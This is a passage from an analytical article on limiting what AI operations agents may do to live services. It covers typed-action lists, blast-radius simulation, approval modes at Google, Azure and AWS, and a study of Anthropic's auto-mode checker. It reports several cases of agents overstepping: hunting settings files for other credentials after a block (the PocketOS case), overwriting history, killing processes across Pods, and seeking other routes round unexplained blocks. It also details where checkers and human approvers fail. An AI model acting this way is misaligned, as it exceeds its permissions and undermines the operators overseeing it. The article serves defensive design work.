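| CircuitBreak | Cuts off calls to an unstable dependency | Reversible | Reset to the default |
| RateLimit | Caps the number of requests | Reversible | Remove the limit |
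| Scale | Adds or removes *N* replicas | Reversible | Scale by −*N* |
| RollbackConfig | Returns settings to an earlier version | Compensatable | Restore the settings it replaced |

"Restartable" means that the microkernel may run the action again if it fails, not that a restart can be undone. The classes specify how the microkernel recovers from a failed plan. They don't measure how much harm an action can do.

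The class also doesn't limit an action's size. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a similar system for Kubernetes that allows only four actions and caps the size of each. A plan may add one replica, add a tenth of a processor core, or move one Pod to another machine. The fourth action returns a service to its previous software image and may not add capacity.

The same action can also carry different risks for different services. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes that switching between front-end servers that store nothing is generally low-risk. A repair to a service that stores data must follow that service's rules for which copy is primary. A list with a single entry for "restart" doesn't record that difference, so an owner may want separate entries.

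Owners can add actions to Bindschaedler's list. For each one they must supply its class, the steps that reverse or compensate for it, and the resources it needs to lock. The list leaves out irreversible actions such as destructive database changes, which a person must authorise separately.

### Which services may restart

Before the agents plan anything, an ordinary algorithm works out which services the plan may act on. It uses recent traces to build a map of calls, then follows them from the service that shows errors to everything that service depends on, directly or indirectly.

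Suppose checkout calls payments, and payments calls a login service. If checkout is failing, the group contains all three. The login service restarts first, then payments, then checkout, so that each service's dependencies are working when it starts. If two services call each other, no such order exists, and the algorithm treats them as one unit.

Each group may contain at most 30 services, and the algorithm cuts off larger groups and flags them for a person. At most five services in a group may restart at once, and any service with more than 20 callers must be drained before it restarts.

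On the Alibaba traces, the algorithm took 21 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, so it can run again for each incident. About 12% of groups reached the cap of 30. Bindschaedler also checked the algorithm against a test application whose dependencies were known. Every dependency it found was real, but it missed 6% of the true ones because the traces were incomplete. The microkernel can't correct these errors because it enforces whatever group the algorithm gives it.

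The group is based on the services that the faulty service calls, but a restart mainly interrupts the services that call it. Draining is meant to protect those callers, but a service with 15 callers can restart without being drained.

### How a plan runs or gets refused

Three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4, prepare each repair. One diagnoses the fault with read-only access, and a second writes the plan. After the microkernel accepts the plan, a third agent reviews it and can still reject it.

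The plan lists its actions in order, the resources they affect, the conditions that must still hold when it runs, and what to do if it fails halfway. The microkernel checks that the agent has permission for each action, that every target is in the group, and that no other plan is using the same resources. It also limits how often actions may run. It checks the conditions again just before the plan runs, so it can reject a plan that has gone out of date.

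When the microkernel refuses a plan, it returns the reason in a fixed format, such as that the service "cart" is outside the group, that the agent lacks permission to restart payments, or that dropping a table is irreversible and needs a person's authorisation. The planner can then revise the plan, with three attempts in all. A specific reason gives the agent a legitimate alternative to looking for another credential, which is what the PocketOS agent did.

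If a step fails, the microkernel reverses the completed steps, runs their compensating actions, or stops, depending on the plan. If a compensating action also fails, the microkernel alerts a person instead of trying to compensate for that failure.

The microkernel keeps a log so it can finish or reverse a plan after it crashes. If it crashes after carrying out a step but before recording it, then, like an agent whose confirmation was lost, it has to check the system's state before repeating a step that isn't idempotent.

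Bindschaedler assumes that the agent makes mistakes but that nobody is attacking it. The design has no defence against instructions planted in a log or against falsified measurements. An attacker who misled the agent could still make it take only the listed actions, provided the agent had no other way to change the system, such as a stray administrator's token.

### Harm with and without the list

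Bindschaedler counts a repair action as harmful if it worsens a service's response time or error rate by more than 10% for more than 30 seconds, compared with the average over the minute before the agent's first action. The first five seconds after an action don't count. For example, if the slowest 1% of requests took at least 200 milliseconds before a restart, the restart is harmful if that figure then stays above 220 milliseconds for more than 30 seconds.

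The live tests used a social-network application with ten services. Agents with unrestricted command-line tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents, while agents with typed actions caused no harm in 30 incidents. There was also no harm when the agent that reviews plans was added, in 50 incidents on the same application and ten on a hotel-booking application.

The absence of harm in 30 incidents does not rule out some risk. If each incident had an 11.6% chance of harm, all 30 would still be harmless one time in 40, which is why the 95% interval for the risk runs from 0 to 12%. Another 100 incidents with five kinds of fault, including network failures and overloaded processors, also passed without harm.

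In simulated incidents based on the Alibaba map, 100 for each arrangement, the harm rate was 77% with unrestricted tools, 24% with typed actions, and 4% with typed actions and the reviewing agent. Bindschaedler explains that the simulated rates are higher than the live ones because the simulation assumes the worst about how far harm spreads from busy services. The simulated rate was indeed higher with typed actions, but it was lower than the live rate with unrestricted tools.

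The ten-service application was also too small to test the limits on scope. None of its services can have more than nine callers, so the rule about draining services with more than 20 callers never applied, and its largest group had eight services, well under the cap of 30. Bindschaedler reports that raising or lowering the thresholds by half made no difference to harm, but in the live tests, at least, changing these two thresholds could hardly have made a difference. The tests therefore support the list of actions much better than they support the rules for protecting busy services.

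The definition of harm also excludes a good deal of damage. An action could stop the service completely for just over half a minute, failing about 1,000 requests at the test's rate of 30 a second, without counting as harmful. The minute used for comparison usually includes some of the original fault, which makes the agent's own damage harder to detect. An agent that did nothing would score zero, the best possible result. Bindschaedler reports how long recovery took, but not what share of faults the agents repaired with and without the list, so it is unclear whether the list prevented any successful repairs.

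GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models might do less damage with unrestricted tools. The list of permitted repairs would then help less, but there would still be a reason to use it, because it works the same way however good the model is.

### The cost in speed

Kubernetes takes about 10 seconds to restart a failed internal service by itself. With the agents, recovery took about 23 seconds, because the three models needed 13 seconds to diagnose the fault, write the plan and review it. The microkernel's checks took a tenth of a second.

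For services that receive outside traffic, Kubernetes was slower to detect the failure, and the two methods took nearly the same time, 73.4 seconds with the agents and 75.1 without. These figures come from only 15 incidents. A faster model would reduce the 13 seconds.

An owner can avoid most of the delay by letting Kubernetes restart a crashed program as usual and starting the agents only if the restart doesn't help.

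### Simulating a repair

GuardedAct has a list of five typed actions: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting requests and rolling back settings. A language model proposes several of these in order of preference, and GuardedAct tries each one in a simulation.

The simulation contains a simple stand-in for every service, connected as in the live system. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct applies the proposed action to one stand-in and calculates how the effects would spread over the next 60 seconds. It counts a service as degraded while its slowest 1% of requests take more than 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher.

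The blast radius of action *a* is then

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s* | *a*)

where the sum covers every service *s* within three links of the target, *w*(*s*) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the fraction of the simulated minute for which it is degraded. Suppose a restart would degrade a busy checkout service (*w* = 0.8) for 30 seconds and a little-used reporting service (*w* = 0.1) for the whole minute. Its blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.5.

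GuardedAct combines this figure with a score for how easily the type of action can be undone, *r*, to get what Cai and colleagues call rollback confidence:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max)(1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. If *RC* is at least 0.6, GuardedAct runs the action without asking; otherwise, it sends the action to a person.

A restart has an *r* of 0.10, so its confidence is 1 − 0.9(*B* / *B*max). This is at least 0.6 only if the restart's blast radius is no more than about 44% of the largest one proposed. The same calculation gives a limit for each of the other actions.

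| Action | *r* | Largest *B* / *B*max at which it runs unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Roll back settings | 0.90 | 100% |

A proposal to roll back settings always passes. Its confidence can't fall below 0.9, even when the simulation predicts it would do more damage than any other proposal. This is a weakness, because a rollback can also remove later fixes or require a restart.

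Dividing by *B*max also makes an action's confidence depend on what else the model proposes. Suppose it proposes a restart with a blast radius of 2 and one other action with a blast radius of 3. The restart's confidence is 1 − 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.4, so a person has to review it. If the model also proposes a reckless action with a blast radius of 5, the restart's confidence rises to 1 − 0.9 × 2/5, or 0.64, and GuardedAct runs it, even though the restart is no safer than before. When a restart is the only proposal, its own blast radius is the maximum, so it always goes to a person, however little harm it would do. Measuring every action against a fixed maximum would avoid both results.

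### GuardedAct's results

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a social-network application running in 30 Pods, and repeated each 100 times. They counted a trial as recovered if the application was healthy within five minutes. They measured collateral damage as the share of previously unaffected services that were in a worse state after the repair.

| Method | Recovered | Collateral damage | Mean recovery time | Actions sent to people |
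|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's commands run directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Typed actions only | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The list of actions accounts for more than half of the reduction in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%. The simulation, the gate (the rule for whether to ask) and the people account for the rest. Direct execution did worst with a memory leak, damaging 35% of the healthy services because the model's restart disrupted three others.

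GuardedAct's recovery times can't include a realistic wait for people. Recovery took 8.8 seconds longer with GuardedAct than with typed actions alone, and the simulation accounted for 8.2 of those seconds. That leaves 0.6 seconds on average for somebody to review more than a third of the actions. Perhaps the trials that needed a person mostly dropped out of the average, or the test approved actions instantly. Cai and colleagues don't explain who reviewed the actions or how, so some of the improvement credited to GuardedAct may come from an idealised reviewer.

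### Two tests of the gate that disagree

When Cai and colleagues removed the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, depending on the fault. They attribute the drop to risky actions that ran unchecked and caused new failures. In another test, lowering the gate's threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised recovery from 65% to 94%. It also raised harm from under 2% to 12% and cut the share of actions sent to people from 80% to 5%.

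Loosening the gate improved recovery, but removing it made recovery worse. This could be because the gate stops repairs that would break something else but also delays good repairs until a person responds. If so, recovery would be highest with a fairly loose gate and lower with a tighter or looser one.

This is hard to believe given the figures. At a threshold of 0.3, the gate stops only restarts and drains whose blast radius is close to the largest proposed, and just 5% of actions go to people. If each trial involves one action, letting those through could spoil about 5% of trials. The loss could be somewhat larger if trials involve several actions, but probably not large enough to lower recovery from 94% to around 70%, as the claim requires.

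The typed-actions version raises the same doubt. It has neither a gate nor a simulation, yet it recovered in 78% of trials, more than GuardedAct did without its gate. Taken literally, this means that running a simulation and ignoring the result makes repairs less successful. The harm figures don't quite match either. The threshold test puts harm below 4% for thresholds between 0.55 and 0.70, but the main results give 5.2% collateral damage at 0.6. The two tests may have differed in a way that explains these discrepancies.

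An owner shouldn't choose a threshold from these figures. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, since a stricter gate should prevent more damage but delay more repairs. In the threshold test, recovery fell by 29 points while the share of actions sent to people rose by 75 points, so about four recoveries were lost for every ten extra referrals.

### How the two designs differ

Bindschaedler's system and GuardedAct differ most in how they handle restarts. In Bindschaedler's system, a restart is the main repair, and the agent can order one without asking anyone as long as the service is in the permitted group. GuardedAct gives a restart the lowest score of its five actions and often sends it to a person. A restart can't be undone, which GuardedAct's formula takes into account, but it usually does little lasting damage to a service built to restart, which fits the freedom Bindschaedler's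 system gives the agent.

The designs also differ on rollbacks and request limits. Bindschaedler classes a request limit as fully reversible, because the microkernel can remove it, and a settings rollback as only compensatable. GuardedAct scores a rollback at 0.90 and a request limit at 0.45. It derives these scores from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries, so the scores may reflect what happened to go wrong in those cases.

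Bindschaedler counts harmful actions, while Cai and colleagues count damaged services, so their harm figures can't be compared directly. Typed actions alone caused no harm in 30 of Bindschaedler's live incidents but damaged 14.2% of healthy services in the GuardedAct tests. This may be because Bindschaedler's version checks each target against the permitted group, while the version in the GuardedAct tests runs whatever typed action the model chooses.

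A system could combine these methods by first restricting the targets, then simulating the remaining actions and refusing any whose blast radius exceeds a fixed limit. It could also save the earlier state and undo failed repairs, as Stratus does. Undoing allows more kinds of repair than a short list of permitted actions does, but users experience the damage before the system undoes it. Bindschaedler compares the two approaches only in principle, and no experiment has tested them on the same incidents.

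### How realistic the simulation is

Engineers estimated the effects of repairs before language models were used for this work. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) ranks possible repairs to a data-centre network by their effect on all its connections, because a repair that seems to help at the faulty link can slow traffic elsewhere. With this method, too, operators decide in advance on a limited set of repairs for each type of failure.

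GuardedAct's stand-ins replay measurements from before the repair. The simulation can predict a new effect of the repair, such as a retry storm, only if somebody has programmed the stand-ins to retry. The simulation also needs a complete map of the services, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge fast-changing systems may not have.

A more faithful simulation runs real copies of the programs. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), which deals with recovery from cyberattacks, proposes taking snapshots of the affected system, starting them in a private cloud, and running the repair there first. A copied service would retry failed requests if the original was written to do so. But copying hundreds of services takes time and machines, and the copies still need realistic traffic.

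Any copy also goes out of date. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), on the control of mobile networks, warns that differences between the simulated and real states can produce wrong predictions. Its design continues without the simulation if the two states differ too much. For a repair that is hard to undo, an owner might prefer the system to stop and ask, because the repair was trusted on the basis of the simulation.

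### Repairs that nobody listed

A fixed list of allowed actions excludes useful commands as well as dangerous ones. Bindschaedler's list would have covered only part of the repairs in the major outages of 2025. It includes an action for limiting incoming work, as Amazon's engineers did, but its Restart action applies to a whole service and can't be limited to particular machines. It has no action for starting new copies more slowly or sending requests to other databases, both of which Google's engineers did.

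GuardedAct can't add replicas, so it has no direct remedy for a service that is too small for its traffic. Neither list lets an agent free a full disk by deleting old logs or correct wrong values in a database. Habibi and Leon-Garcia acknowledge that software bugs, damaged data and failures at outside suppliers may still need people.

An agent may overlook the right action even when it is on the list. In one of Habibi and Leon-Garcia's replayed incidents, the remedy was to move a program that was competing with a busy program on the same machine. The prompt listed the move as an allowed action but omitted it from the written explanation. Three Claude models all chose the move only after the researchers added it to the explanation.

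Owners can add to the list of permitted repairs, but each new action needs a tested recovery method and gives a mistaken agent another way to do harm. A reasonable approach is to record the repairs that agents request but aren't allowed to make, then add those that engineers repeatedly do by hand, while rare repairs can stay with people.

The list doesn't have to restrict how an agent investigates. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnosis methods on 90 recorded failures. With three mid-priced models, simple harnesses that let the model decide how to investigate or reason named the faulty component correctly in 65% to 77% of cases. Agents whose programs prescribed part of the investigation did so in 16% to 53%. The comparison doesn't prove that the prescribed steps caused the lower scores, but it gives owners no reason to restrict reading as tightly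 as changes.

### When the diagnosis names the wrong service

Typed actions give little protection against a sensible repair applied to the wrong service. Even the most accurate run in Bi and colleagues' comparison, which used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in about 11% of cases. The researchers also left out incidents with several faults, which are probably harder.

One of their cases shows how such a mistake could pass every check. A shop's inventory service had lost its connection to its own Pods, so it refused all calls from the shopping-cart service. The cart reported errors, while the inventory service reported none because no requests reached it. An agent following a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs identified the cart as the cause. If an operations agent then tried to restart the cart, the restart would be allowed, because the action would be on Bindschaedler's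 list and the cart would be in the permitted group. It would interrupt shoppers still browsing their baskets and leave the inventory service unreachable.

Cai and colleagues concede that GuardedAct can also run an action on the wrong service without asking for confirmation, if the action appears harmless in simulation. The simulation estimates how much damage a restart would do, but not whether the restart would address the fault.

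Habibi and Leon-Garcia add a check on which service a repair targets. If traces show that a request spends most of its time in a service further down the chain, their software blocks adding replicas or processor capacity anywhere else. They tested this by overloading the machine that ran one such service, which made the front end look slow. An agent using Claude Sonnet chose the right service in all five runs, as did a version with fixed rules. Kubernetes' ordinary scaling, which is based only on resource use, never chose the right service.

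That check depends on the traces containing the faulty service. In the inventory case, refused calls would leave no trace inside the inventory service, so the evidence might still point to the cart. The checking software accepted 77 of 78 recorded proposals from Claude models and refused one for asking for too many replicas. It rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, such as requests for 99 replicas or to delete a namespace. Those results show it enforces the list and the caps, but a permitted action on the wrong service can look the same as a correct one.

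An owner could require the agent to present evidence for its diagnosis before it runs any repair. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test with 754 recorded faults, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. Requiring evidence would therefore delay many correct repairs as well as wrong ones, at least until the agent collected what was missing.

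## When should an agent ask a person first, and does asking work?

A person who knows the service might notice that a permitted repair is aimed at the wrong target. Many products therefore pause for confirmation, which is a person's explicit approval of a particular action before the harness executes it. Google, Microsoft and AWS ask for confirmation before some repairs to live services, but they differ on which repairs.

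### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for the agents that help run Google's services.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves a repair | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person | A person | A person |
| L1, assisted | The agent | A person | A person |
| L2, partial | The agent | A person | The agent |
| L3, high | The agent | Software, in well-defined cases | The agent |
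| L4, full | The agent | Software | The agent, over several steps |

At L4 the agent also handles incidents that no written procedure covers. It tries another repair if the first doesn't help, and rolls back a repair that makes things worse.

AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, works at two of these levels. It repairs minor incidents without approval (L3), but an engineer has to accept its proposal before a critical operation (L2). After a repair, it waits for a set time and investigates again if the alert is still active. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident and its notes to an engineer.

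AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but Google publishes no error rate for the repairs the agent makes without approval. The benefits Google reports come from L1 tools, which leave the decision to people. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers a suggested cause shortened the average time to stop the harm by 10%. Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Both figures support letting software investigate, but they don't measure the results of letting it act alone.

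An agent moves up a level one type of incident at a time, after its proposals have matched the repairs that engineers confirmed as correct in past incidents. The match has to be exact, so "roll back" doesn't count unless the agent also names the right program and version. Engineers confirm some of these repairs when they mark an incident as under control. Software suggests which repair worked, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. An engineer who accepts without reading could add a wrong answer to the data used to decide whether the agent may act without approval.

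### Google's gateway

AI Operator can't change production directly. It sends each request to a separate program, Actus, which turns the request into a concrete plan. Actus then performs a dry run, which reports what the action would do without doing it. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs. Actus also checks that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress.

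Google's risk assessment depends on current conditions, such as releases in progress and the time of day. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be low-risk at night but high-risk at the region's busiest hour. If an agent asks to act without approval (L3) and Actus finds a raised risk, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.

Google gives agents their own identities instead of letting them use an employee's credentials, and grants access only when a task needs it. Systems can then reserve some actions for people, and the logs record whether a person or an agent made a change. Limits on how often an agent may act protect against runaway loops. In an emergency, engineers can press a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions, blocks new ones, or withdraws L3 permission everywhere. Pausing an action doesn't undo the changes it has already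 made.

A restart of the wrong service could still pass all these checks, just as a list of permitted actions could allow it. The dry run would correctly predict that the restart was harmless, so nothing would prompt Actus to ask an engineer, who might have known that the fault was elsewhere.

### Azure's modes

Azure SRE Agent has three modes. In read-only mode it only investigates and advises. In Review mode it proposes each change to Azure resources and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards.

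Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and Autonomous mode for staging. However, a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of alert, is set to Autonomous by default. The agent's general default is Review, but it applies only to plans with no setting of their own. A new production plan therefore runs in Autonomous mode, against Microsoft's recommendation, unless its owner changes the setting.

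Another limit of Review mode is that the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for changes to Azure resources. If the agent has tools for sending email or posting messages, it can use them without asking. It may therefore have to ask before restarting a test server but not before emailing customers, even though a sent email can't be recalled. Microsoft offers other controls for these actions, but the owner has to set them up separately.

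Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve a change. When the agent needs to borrow an administrator's permissions, even in Autonomous mode, the button reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". The administrator must then decide both whether the change is a good idea and whether to lend the agent their permissions to make it. Someone who clicks quickly may consider only the first.

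Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, watching the agent for two to four weeks, and then switching the types of action that people consistently approve to Autonomous. That is a short trial for estimating how often the agent fails. Even if it restarts a service 20 times without trouble, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, since an agent with that rate would complete 20 restarts without a failure about one time in 20. Consistent approval is even weaker evidence, because people can approve an action without checking it.

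### AWS's single-use permissions

Until August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could open tickets and support cases but could not repair a service or make any other change. AWS presented this limit as protection against malicious instructions hidden in logs. On 25 August, AWS added the ability to make other changes, each of which an operator must approve. Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week and quotes AWS's documentation for it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

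The owner first gives the agent a role that limits what it can do. According to AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made role allows almost every operation on every resource, except most of those that manage accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent never works with the whole role. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues a temporary credential that covers only that operation and its targets. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains.

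In AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses and the operator's answer includes the identifier of the waiting tool call, so the answer is tied to one request. AWS gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as sample button labels but doesn't define "broader" there. Any approval that covers more than one action reduces interruptions by letting some actions run without the person seeing them first.

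Takayama tested the agent on two faults. In the first, he removed the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule, but the operation wasn't on AWS's list, so the repair could not run even though the role allowed it. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the agent's request to add it, and the application recovered.

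AWS DevOps Agent refuses some operations even after a person approves them. It won't delete resources such as servers, databases or storage. It also won't start a new server and give it a role, because the server could then do things the agent isn't allowed to do.

| Product | Acts without asking | Asks first | Refuses even with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Repairs in minor incidents | Critical operations, and requests that Actus finds risky | Not published |
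| Azure SRE Agent, Review | Emails and messages | Changes to Azure resources | Deletions, commands for stored secrets, changes to resources with a read-only lock |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous | Changes within its permissions | Anything that needs borrowed permissions | The same as in Review |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigation | Every change | Deletions, handing a role to another resource, anything not on AWS's list |

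The AWS row describes the product as it was in August 2026. A SiliconANGLE headline from 1 December, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), suggests that AWS has since become more willing to let agents act alone.

### How often people say yes

The best figures on how often people approve an agent's requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%.

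Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But they may also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer a different design.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

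Approval fatigue and automation bias can both make an approver less careful. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion more than the evidence warrants, and it can affect even the first request. Both are understandable in someone who approves an agent's commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a person who approves everything without reading is right 999 times and comes to see reading as a waste of time.

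Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security shares this concern. In an interview in The Register, reported in Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, he compares approvers with hospital staff who stop reacting to alarms after too many false ones. He argues that human supervision isn't necessarily the best safeguard, and prefers automated permission rules for agents that act several times a minute. His position doesn't have to conflict with AWS's product for customers, which asks about every change but makes requests far less often than that.

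### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic commissioned a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

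Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the checker had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the checker made almost no difference.

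People also refused dangerous commands less often as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who always clicked fast. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have affected them. An engineer who approves a restart of her employer's payment service has much more reason to read the request. She also usually knows the service, whereas the testers didn't know the projects they were given. The study therefore probably underestimates how carefully engineers review production changes. However, nobody has published a similar test with on-call engineers, who may be half asleep when they read the request.

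Anthropic sells the product that did better in the study and cited the results as a reason to make it the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the checker. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

Data from real use support the study's finding, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the sessions, and flagged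 sessions aren't typical.

### A model as the approver

The automated checker is part of a setting called auto mode. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker that a dangerous action is safe. Removing the tool output keeps out instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

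The checker's quick first stage decides only whether an action looks suspicious, and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage examines whatever the first flags. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

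The checker did less well on Anthropic's most realistic test, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent doing real work had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The 89% in the study with testers came from commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, which are easier to judge.

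Several of the actions the checker should block resemble accidents with live systems. In one, an agent hit a login error and searched settings files for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 Pods and deleting resources that hundreds of graphics processors were using to train models.

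Despite the results of its own study, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice is consistent with the study if careful review of a few changes works much better than clicking through hundreds. That is plausible, and the decline from 17% to 5% supports it slightly, but the study didn't test careful review.

### What a useful request contains

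A person can refuse a bad repair only if the request gives some sign that it is bad. The command `kubectl rollout restart deployment/api` doesn't show which cluster it will reach or how busy the service is. Microsoft's two sample requests are better. One names the service and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The other, for prod-api, lists the agent's evidence but not the expected downtime. Neither shows which other services depend on the target or what to do if the restart fails.

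The European service in the earlier example has ten replicas and receives 400 requests a second at night. A fuller confirmation request for it might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact target | "api" in the "shop" namespace of the European production cluster |
| Expected effect | Gradual restart with at most two replicas stopped at once. The other eight can handle 960 requests a second |
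| Blast radius | Checkout and search call this service and may see a few failed requests |
| Way back | None for the restart itself. If replacements fail to start, eight replicas keep running |
| Evidence | Slow responses in Europe only, since 1:30. No recent release. Database response times not yet checked |
| Expiry | In 15 minutes, or as soon as fewer than ten replicas are ready |

The line about the database may be the most useful one, because it shows the engineer what to check. A request that lists only the evidence in favour of the action encourages automation bias. The expiry protects against an approval that arrives after conditions have changed.

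Software should fill in the request's target and expected effect, because an agent that has misunderstood the system will repeat the misunderstanding in its request. PocketOS had no confirmation step, but if its agent had written a request, the request would probably have described deleting a staging volume. The software should take the target from the actual command and the credential it will use, and the expected effect from a dry run. The agent needs to supply only its reasons, labelled as its own. Anthropic's checker applies the same principle more strictly and ignores the agent's reasons altogether.

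A dry run lets the approver check the agent's account of what it will do. If the agent describes removing a few duplicate resources but the dry run lists the production database, the approver can refuse without understanding the agent's reasoning. Repair plans can also include steps for checking that a repair worked and for reverting it, as the plans written by AWS's agent do.

All this has to be short enough to read during an outage. The target and the worst likely effect belong in the first line, because an engineer may read only that line.

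### Rules in a prompt and rules the platform enforces

An owner can write "always ask before deleting anything" in the agent's prompt. The model processes this rule along with the logs, the task and everything else in its context, and its next action will usually follow it. But the harness will still execute a deletion if the model overlooks the rule, treats the case as an exception, or doesn't recognise that a command deletes something.

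A rule that the platform enforces applies later, when separate code decides whether to execute the action string. AWS's temporary credentials work this way. If an operator approves a new network route and the agent then tries to stop a server, the request fails because the credential doesn't cover stopping servers, regardless of the model's reasoning. An Azure lock has the same effect on the resource it protects. Google goes further and wants its underlying tools to be incapable of taking down production by themselves, whether a person or an agent uses them.

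Auto mode is in between because the agent can't skip the check, but another language model decides and is sometimes wrong. The model can interpret a vague request or a command hidden inside a script, which a fixed rule often can't. An owner can use fixed rules for the few actions that must never happen and a model for the many that depend on context.

Platform rules fail when they cover only one way to take an action, as in the earlier example of a settings file that triggers a restart. This is why AWS stops its agent from giving a role to a new server. It is also why Claude Code suspends users' blanket permissions for programming languages such as Python while auto mode is on, since an agent allowed to run any Python script could put any command inside one.

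Prompts are still useful because an agent is less likely to work against a rule when the prompt explains the reason for it. Brandwine reports that an agent told to upgrade a database may treat deleting it as a valid step. If software blocks the deletion without explaining why, the agent tries to reach the same goal another way. Amazon got much better results when it explained that the action would affect production. Brandwine recommends putting the constraint in the original instructions.

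### When the wait is worth it

An engineer who approves an agent's actions can know things that no agent can access. She may have heard that a ticket sale starts in eight minutes, or that a colleague is halfway through moving the database. She may remember that the service took an hour to recover from its last restart. Google's check for concurrent actions catches some of these conflicts, but only if somebody has recorded them in a system.

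Against this, the service stays broken while the agent waits. Suppose the probability that a repair is wrong is *p*, the person catches a share *c* of wrong repairs, and each catch saves *L* minutes of downtime. Asking reduces the average downtime only if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *w*

where *w* is the wait in minutes. This assumes that the person never refuses a good repair, and that after refusing a bad one they immediately know the right one.

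In the earlier outage example, catching a wrong change to a setting saves 10 minutes and catching a wrong deletion saves 770. If the diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking saves the following amounts on average, before subtracting the time spent waiting for an answer.

| Share of mistakes the person catches | Changing a setting | Deleting and rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the study after 50 requests | 3 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
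| 17%, as in the study early in a session | 10 seconds | 13.1 minutes |
| 90%, for a careful reviewer (invented) | 54 seconds | 69.3 minutes |

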